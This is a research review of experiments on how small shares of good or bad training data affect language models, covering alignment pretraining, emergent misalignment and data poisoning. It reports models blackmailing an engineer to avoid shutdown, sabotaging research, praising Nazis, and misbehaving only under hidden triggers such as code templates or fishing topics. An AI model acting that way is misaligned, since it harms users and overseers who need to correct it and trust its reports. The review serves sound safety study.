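Scattered errors therefore help most with questions about dates and the like, which people get wrong in many different ways. They can't help when a model has to choose between one good action and one bad one, as in some of the main experiments on good examples.

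### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of one model for *Alignment Pretraining*, using texts that differed mainly in their content about AI. The model was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it on 500 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better text in a stage called midtraining.

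The training data for one version included an extra 5.5 billion tokens of AI-written documents about AIs that behave well when the stakes are high. These made up just under 1% of the total. They included news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots. Each described an AI that chose the good option and had reasons for rejecting the other.

The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the first AI's goals. The documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, with an average of about 2,800 documents for each. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety, and no documents covered them. The table shows how often each version chose the bad option before any fine-tuning.

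| Training text | Covered questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good documents worked much better than removing text about AI. Adding the same amount of documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate only from 45% to 51% on the covered questions and did not raise it on the others.

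Most of the benefit remained after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues trained every version on the same set of about two million example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterward, the version whose training data included the good documents chose badly 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary version. When the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 9% and 34%.

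They also tried adding the documents late, using a tenth as many.

| When the model read the good documents | Tokens | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% |
| Only in midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% |
| Only in a short extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% |

Before fine-tuning, the documents added last had the largest effect, but they made up half of the text in the extra stage, so they were no longer a small share. After fine-tuning, the version trained on good documents throughout did best, though only slightly better than the one trained on them at the very end. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so a difference of two points may be due to chance.

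### Did the good documents outweigh the bad?

The rate of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%, a reduction of 80%. For good documents making up 1% of the text to supply 80% of the influence, each would have to count about 400 times as much as other text. This looks like strong evidence that models give good guidance extra weight.

But most of the other 99% had nothing to do with how an AI should behave. The filter that Tice and colleagues used to find text about AI flagged about 9% of the ordinary text, or 50 billion tokens. The good documents were therefore about 10% of what the model read about AI, and a w of about 36 would be enough. Even 36 is too high, because the filter also flagged a lot of neutral technical writing. Very little ordinary text describes an AI choosing how to design its successor, and the model had read thousands of good documents about that kind of choice. If good documents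 made up 80% of the text on such dilemmas, they would need no extra weight.

The ordinary model also had no strong habit of choosing badly. It chose the bad option in 45% of two-option questions, when a coin toss would have chosen it in 50%. It was the model most inclined to choose an option by its position in the list, and always picking the first option would also give 50%, because the researchers averaged over both orders. Some of the 45% came from what the model had read, since removing text about AI lowered it to 31%. But the good documents seem mostly to have given the model a preference it lacked, rather than outweighed a larger number of bad documents.

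Less specific good examples worked far less well than the documents about high-stakes choices. Tice and colleagues tried about 880 million tokens of old novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which the AI is a cheerful companion. A model that gave good characters extra weight should have benefited from these stories too. Tice and colleagues suggest that the stories spend most of their words on plot and scenery, or that a model this small can't apply the lessons of a gentle story to a harder situation.

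Most likely, the model could already recognise the honest option because its training data included a great deal of human writing about honesty and betrayal, and the documents taught it that an AI is the sort of character who takes that option.

### Tests less like the training documents

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a trial of the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. One copy was trained on about 340 million tokens about good AIs, a second on the same amount about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through long reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts at tasks more likely. The tasks were mostly maths and coding, with no safety training.

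On the questions from the original study, the copy with good documents did best and the copy with bad documents did worst, though the gaps were smaller. Other tests didn't show the same pattern. In ordinary chat, the copies with either kind of document generally behaved as well as the copy with neither, or better, and on most tests the kind of document made no difference. In tasks where the model acted on its own, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the three copies did equally well on average.

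If documents about bad AIs help as much as documents about good ones, the good examples can't be what helped. OpenAI suggests that both kinds make the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model, so that it learns good conduct more easily later. One of Tice and colleagues' results fits this. After fine-tuning, their model trained with documents about bad AIs throughout chose the bad option 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. But when they added those documents late, the model ended up worse than the ordinary one.

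Anthropic had more success with different documents. It has written a constitution for its Claude models, a long description of the character and values it wants them to have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about this constitution and on stories about AIs that live up to it. They tested whether a model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

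These documents gave reasons and described a whole character, which may be why they helped in situations they didn't cover. But the two companies used different models and tests, and OpenAI's reinforcement learning did not reward good conduct, so the documents may not explain the difference.

### Why the reasons mattered more than the number of examples

In 2023, researchers fine-tuned LIMA, a model with 65 billion parameters, on only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of questions and answers. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use. On that view, the 1,000 examples selected behaviour the model had already learned, and they didn't have to outweigh anything.

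Later experiments support the idea that a small set of examples can be enough, but also show that its content matters a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of conversations, then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning examples | Tokens | Took the bait |
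|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing hardly helped, even though the situations closely resembled the test. Examples of an AI advising users on their own dilemmas resembled the test much less, yet they matched the effect of 28 times as much text about an AI resisting temptation. They also did better on a broader check of the model's behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the final step of having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better, the model misbehaved on the test 19% of the time.

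Another of their results points to selection. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If its earlier safety training had just outweighed the bad examples in its pretraining, the name should have made little difference. The good behaviour seems to have come partly from a character that the name Claude helped to evoke.

Developers can also reward good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model then behaved better on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training didn't cover. This method can make a rare good answer common, because the answer's influence on training depends on its score rather than its share of the text. But the model must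 occasionally produce the answer before training can reward it, so this method also selects from what the model already does.

### Whether later training undoes the benefit

Good examples introduced late in training can have a large effect, but so can whatever training follows them. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach concern for animals to Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. They chose this value partly because developers rarely train for it, so other training was less likely to affect the results. Their documents were reports and policy papers in which capable institutions routinely considered animal welfare, and none told the model to care about animals.

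After training on about 3,000 of these documents, the model scored 77% on a test of 26 questions about the treatment of animals. A model fine-tuned on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. But the first model was trained on 5.1 million tokens of this material and the second on only 0.19 million, so the comparison doesn't show that documents work better. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, and it may have favoured answers worded like the documents.

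The advantage disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 5,000 unrelated examples, which were ordinary instructions and answers with nothing in them against animals. The documents' effect on the models' answers was therefore easy to undo.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, made later training contradict the documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, under which each voyage goes to a qualified crew that has had few voyages that year, or pick the cheapest crew. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the price later pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter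 90% of the time.

They repeated the fine-tuning after changing 164 of the examples (2%) so that the AI violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recited the charter and claimed to prefer it about as often as before.

The result also held in reverse. A model trained on text about AIs maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 46% after fine-tuning in which 2% of the examples favoured the charter. The small set had a large effect in both directions, as we should expect if examples are influential because they come late in training rather than because they are good.

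In 98% of the examples, both motives led to the same choice, so those examples gave no reason to prefer either motive. The remaining 2%, or 164 examples, were the only clear evidence at that stage of training. They overrode the much larger set of earlier documents, but the other 8,028 examples did not contradict them.

The documents did have some effect beyond that of fine-tuning. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven rules. Models trained with and without the documents learned those five equally well. For the two rules with no examples, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Much of this gain came from documents that showed an AI applying the two rules, and it shrank when the researchers replaced them with general descriptions.

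### Good examples from the start

If the effects of documents added late in training are easy to undo, the effects of good examples throughout training might last longer. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested this by taking all the documents that a classifier had marked as harmful, plus an equal amount of harmless text, and inserting a short comment at a random point in each document. These comments were first-person judgments of the preceding text, based on a written set of values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55% to the training text.

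A special marker came before every comment, and the same marker later introduced the assistant's answers in conversation, so the good source had a cue and a consistent character. The harmful text stayed in the training data, and the model learned to predict it too.

The researchers trained models with three billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. For some models, they included the comments in the training data from the start, and for others, only near the end. They then fine-tuned all the models in the same way, on answers written in the character of the comments.

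The models given the comments early followed the written values better. They also made better choices in moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered, and they ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their values. The models given the comments late did no better on the dilemmas than models trained without the comments, and they ranked learning and creativity highest. The advantage of early comments on the dilemmas was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model trained on less text, and 19 points in the larger one.

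Late comments were enough to make models better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. On this measure, they worked better than early comments alone.

Tice and colleagues found that most of the benefit could come from documents added late in training, but their test questions were closer to their documents. Together, the two results suggest that a model can learn what to do in familiar situations from late examples, but may need to start earlier to learn values that apply more widely. Minder and colleagues used much smaller models than the leading ones, so it isn't clear whether the advantage keeps growing with model size.

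The benefit shrank when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary answers instead of answers written in the same character as the comments. The small share of good text had given the model a character it could imitate, but fine-tuning had to train the model to adopt it.

### Using good text to remove bad text

Developers can also use a small set of good examples to decide which other text to keep. "Good" here means well written and informative, and has little to do with morals. They train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell the good examples from ordinary web text. They then use it to score every web page and train the model on only the highest-scoring pages. A few thousand good documents can therefore affect the selection of trillions of tokens.

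Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first released in 2025, that filters based on a set of good examples mostly don't work by finding more text like that set, although people have generally assumed they do. They trained models of 350 million parameters on text filtered with different good sets. Stricter filtering usually improved the models' answers to school science questions, but it often made them worse at predicting the good set itself, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

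The classifier scores a page by how much more common that kind of page is in the good set than on the web. In an invented example, recipes make up 10% of both the good set and the web, while explanations of chemistry make up 2% of the good set and 0.1% of the web. The classifier scores chemistry higher because it is 20 times as common in the good set as on the web, even though recipes make up more of the good set.

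Nait Saada and colleagues also found that training on filtered web text can work better than training on the good set, even when the good set is large enough to train a model by itself. A good set often contains some poor material, and the filter gives less weight to the parts that look like ordinary web text. With filtering, the good text doesn't have to outweigh the bad, because developers discard much of the bad text.

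Tice and colleagues' finding that adding good documents works better than removing text about AI conflicts with this less than it seems to. They removed text by keyword, which also took out neutral and helpful discussions of AI, and a model that has never read about an AI's difficult choices has little guidance when it has to make one. Their ordinary web text also came from DCLM, a public collection that its makers had already filtered with a classifier, so even in their experiment the good documents weren't mixed with the worst of the web.

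### When labels speed up learning

Developers could keep bad text and label it instead of throwing it away. Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, worked out mathematically when such labels help. They studied simple statistical problems in which a learner estimates an unknown quantity from examples labeled good or bad.

Without labels, the error normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. With exact labels, it can shrink in proportion to 1/n, so halving it takes only twice as many. Leaving constants aside, 10,000 examples would reduce the error to a hundredth of its starting size without labels and to a ten-thousandth with exact labels.

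As a simple case, suppose the unknown quantity is the centre of a bell curve, and an example counts as good if it lies within 1 unit of the centre. A good example at 4.1 means the centre is between 3.1 and 5.1, and another at 5.8 means it is between 4.8 and 6.8, so the centre must be between 4.8 and 5.1. Each further good example either narrows this range or leaves it unchanged. In this case, the good examples alone are enough to produce the faster rate.

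The faster rate depends on treating every label as a strict rule. If someone wrongly labels an example at 6.5 as good, the centre would have to be between 5.5 and 7.5, which is impossible given the first example. When labels contain random errors, the learner has to treat them as evidence instead of rules. Jourdan and Flammarion show that labels can still make the estimate more accurate then, but the error again shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

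The proofs cover bell curves and a few similar distributions, not language models. They also assume that the labels depend directly on the quantity being learned. Labels for good conduct are unlikely to be exact, since two careful people can disagree about whether an answer was honest or merely tactless. A developer who labelled training text for conduct could still expect some benefit, but probably not the faster rate.

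## Language models trained with a small share of bad examples

A small influence can harm as well as help. Mentoring relationships that broke down seem to have hurt some children, and briefly training a language model on bad examples can change how it behaves on subjects the examples don't cover.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for the security flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. Broad bad behaviour that appears after a model trains on narrow bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

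The best-known figure for how often it happened is 20%, but that comes from eight questions the team picked afterwards for their interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained one comparison model on secure code written for the same requests, and another on the same insecure code but with users asking for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. Since the second model's insecure code was identical to the original, the code's apparent purpose must have made the difference.

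Changing the purpose of the examples didn't completely remove the effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a later model, on the "teaching" examples. It behaved well on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

The bad examples in the original experiment were a tiny share of the model's total training data, but they made up all of the fine-tuning data. The model was trained on them last, with no other examples at that stage to contradict them. Small sets of good examples often have the same advantages.

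Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models that anyone can download. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the other 12 did so consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. One was DeepSeek-V3.1. When asked to complete "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", a copy trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while a copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

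The broad misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment, also appeared late in training. After about 1,000 examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the skill of writing insecure code but showed no significant sign of misbehaving more broadly. In five of the seven training runs that produced emergent misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill.

Smaller models can still become misaligned, but insecure code is a fairly weak trigger. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that wrong advice about health, law or car repairs misaligned GPT-4o more than insecure code did. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) produced broad misbehaviour in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters by training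 them on bad advice and similar material.

### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the answers were bad.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tested more subjects by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, with 10% to 90% of the examples wrong. The paper contradicts itself about the smaller shares of wrong examples.

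| Part of the paper | Performance with 10–25% wrong | Safety with 10–25% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Much worse | Not much affected |
| Results | Little change | Little change |
| Discussion | Much worse | About ten times as many dangerous or misaligned answers |

The paper's descriptions of its graphs fit the results section best. Performance fell steeply once more than 50% of the examples were wrong. Safety suffered noticeably only beyond 75%, and for code it didn't suffer at all. The original GPT-4o gave dangerous answers to only one in 400 questions, so even a tenfold rise could look small on a graph. All three parts of the paper agree that models trained on at least 50% correct examples were far more reliable than those trained on fewer, though they rarely matched the original model.

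These thresholds may be falsely reassuring, because diluting bad examples can hide their effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But when they told it to write its answers in a template that looked like code, the rate was 25.0%. With the same template and only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3%.

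So when the prompt contained the cue, the share of bad examples hardly mattered. A model can learn to behave one way for prompts that look like code and another way for everything else, just as it can learn to give good advice after a special symbol. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, good and bad answers followed the same kinds of request, so the model had no cue to separate them.

The cue can also be an everyday topic. In another experiment, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to do so in the maritime industry. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were misaligned.

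Askin and colleagues studied bad examples in pretraining. They built an artificial language in which every question had two acceptable answers, and arbitrarily called one of them "misaligned". They then trained a very small model in three stages:

1. In pretraining, it saw both kinds of answer, with the misaligned kind making up between 32.5% and 100%.
2. In a first round of fine-tuning, it learned to give the aligned answer to everything.
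3. In a second, short round, it learned to give the misaligned answer to one type of question on one topic.

The researchers measured how far the misaligned answers spread to other topics. On the task the model found hardest, the spread roughly doubled, from about 7% to 15%, as the misaligned share in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. The effects of early exposure to bad answers can therefore persist through a round of good training and make later damage spread further, at least on tasks the model has not learned well.

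But this experiment can't show that bad examples are especially powerful, because the two kinds of answer differed only in their labels. Swapping the labels would turn it into a study of good examples. Also, 32.5% is not a small share.

A much smaller amount, as few as 250 planted documents, can instil one particular behaviour whatever the size of the model or its training set, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025).

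### What kind of character would do this?

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this explanation in detail. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. Each new example is evidence about what this assistant is like. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless, so training on such answers makes the assistant more like that sort of person. Writing flawed code for a teacher who requested it isn't evidence of malice or carelessness, because the writer is only being helpful.

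A hypothetical example shows how a few answers could matter so much. Suppose the odds are 999 to 1 that the assistant is helpful rather than malicious. A malicious assistant hides a flaw in half of its programs, and a helpful one leaves a flaw in 1% by accident. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. After two flawed programs, the probability of malice is about 71%, and after three it is above 99%. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would supply it, and the odds would not change.

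The same reasoning suggests that a good example is often weaker evidence than a bad one. If a malicious assistant also writes sound code half the time, each sound program only about doubles the odds that the assistant is helpful, and it takes about six to cancel one flawed program. A good example would count for more if it showed the assistant resisting a temptation that a malicious one would almost never resist, or giving its reasons. Real training seems to change a model much more gradually than this calculation implies, because DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant sign of broader misbehavior after training on about 1,000 insecure programs.

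Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiment and directs the research group Truthful AI, discussed with Qureshi (2026) on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* why the model doesn't become malicious about code and kind about everything else. He thinks a person like that would be very odd and hardly ever appears in the text that models learn from, so a generally bad character is an easier fit.

Wang and colleagues found good evidence for this account. They looked for patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that became stronger after bad fine-tuning, and one of these normally responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" pattern to the original model made it misbehave, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. The pattern was already stronger when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model did not yet fail any of the behaviour tests.

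They also trained models by reinforcement learning, where the only feedback was a score that rewarded bad answers. A score carries very little information, yet the models became broadly misaligned, which suggests that they could already play a bad character before this training. Some of the models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

Facts about a character can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's life, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 answers made up 2.9% of the training set. Each was harmless by itself, none was about politics, and all used an unusual format. When users requested that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and became broadly misaligned. Otherwise it behaved normally.

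It also seems to matter whether the assistant is the one misbehaving in the examples, since a story about a villain is little evidence that the assistant is one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on web pages about villains and domination did not reliably misalign them, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same pages did.

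Askin and colleagues found that misbehaviour generally spread more to prompts with the same task as the bad examples, such as tutoring, than to prompts on the same topic, such as medicine. This fits less well with the idea that the assistant simply became a bad character, because it should then behave badly whatever the task. The difference may be partly because some tasks, such as summarising a passage, leave less room for harmful answers.

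Good examples can also cause bad behaviour. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on answers that were all appropriate in their own setting then gave similar answers where they were inappropriate. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%, depending on the model. These models may have applied a learned way of answering in the wrong setting without becoming worse in character.

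*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested. Other researchers emphasise the intention or context that the examples imply, which is close to the explanation based on character, or properties of the training process. More than one of these explanations could be right.

### Can good examples repair the damage?

Misalignment caused by bad training examples can seem easy to repair. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on secure ones. After 120 secure programs, 0.1% of its answers to their test questions were misaligned. Training it instead on 120 correct answers about health, which were unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

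This doesn't mean that one good example offsets 50 bad ones, because GPT-4o had been well behaved before and the good examples only had to restore behavior it had already learned. The effect of the first few hundred bad examples might also have taken as many good examples to undo as the effect of all 6,000.

Even the length of the answers can distort the result. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones. About 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, and it resisted the second round of bad advice. When the researchers made the answers similar in length, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the repaired model again.

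Training on good examples can also leave misalignment that ordinary questions don't reveal. After training GPT-4o on the insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but with the code template the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. The rate with the template had been zero before any of this training.

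Such low rates are easy to miss. If a model gives 100 answers to each of eight questions and none is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%.

Even training with no moral content can weaken the effects of earlier examples. Dubiński and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the helpful conversations with Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that concern for animals faded after later training that also used Alpaca. Good and bad lessons may fade for the same reason, and a trace of the concern for animals might also remain when prompts resemble the original documents.

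### Good and bad at equal doses

Evans told Qureshi that he expects good behaviour to generalise much as bad behaviour does. He thinks a misaligned model trained on very ethical behaviour in one narrow area would probably behave more ethically elsewhere too.

He sees a large practical difference, though. A model can be bad in many ways, and almost any of them is a problem, while developers want one very particular kind of good assistant and need it to be extremely reliable. If a billion people use a model each month and one in a thousand encounters seriously bad behaviour, a million people are affected. A small share of good examples could greatly improve a bad model and still leave it far short of what developers need.

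A few experiments have used equal amounts of good and bad material. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, then on the same number of right ones. They did the same with insecure and secure code. The table gives the models' average harmfulness scores, from 0 to 1, alongside results from two earlier experiments.

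| Experiment | Amount of each kind | Effect of bad examples | Effect of good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaugrante and colleagues, trivia | 800 answers | Harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 | Fell from 0.71 to 0.43 |
| Vaugrante and colleagues, code | 6,000 answers | Rose from 0.07 to 0.39 | Fell from 0.39 to 0.24 |
| Baines and colleagues, crews for voyages | 164 of 8,192 examples | Following the charter fell from 90% to 13% | Choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46% |
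| Tice and colleagues, documents about AIs | 5.5 billion tokens | Bad choices rose from 45% to 51% | Fell from 45% to 9% |

In Vaugrante and colleagues' experiments, the good examples reversed a little less than half the damage. The largest model recovered almost completely from training on wrong trivia, and its score fell from 0.80 to 0.18, but the smallest did not recover at all from training on insecure code. These results look much worse than the repair after 120 examples, partly because the researchers used provocative questions and kept only the most harmful of ten answers. A model that gives a harmful answer 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of giving at least one in ten tries.

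The models' descriptions of themselves recovered more fully than their behaviour. After training on wrong trivia answers, they chose the harmful option 92% of the time when asked what they would prefer to do. After further training on correct answers, this fell to 9%, but their harmfulness score was still 0.43. Asking a retrained model about its intentions is therefore a poor way to check whether its behaviour has recovered.

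Bad examples had the larger effect in the first three rows of the table, and good examples had the larger effect in the last. This may be partly because of what the models had already learned. Ordinary text contains many stories about dangerous AIs, so Tice and colleagues' model may have learned little from more of them, while thousands of careful accounts of good AIs were new to it.

Askin and colleagues also found that good teachers influenced students more than misaligned ones did. They had student models learn from a teacher model's outputs or judgments on harmless questions. Misaligned teachers made good students considerably worse, though not as bad as the teachers, while good teachers restored misaligned students almost completely. But all the students had gone through extensive safety training before the experiment, which probably made them easier to restore than to corrupt. The researchers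 also removed visibly bad answers from some of the misaligned teachers' material but didn't filter the good teachers' material.

None of these experiments compares a small share of good guidance in mostly bad pretraining text with an equally small share of bad guidance in mostly good text. Tice and colleagues came closest, but they added both kinds of document to the same ordinary web text. There is also no matching figure for how many good documents would instil a lasting good behaviour in models of every size.
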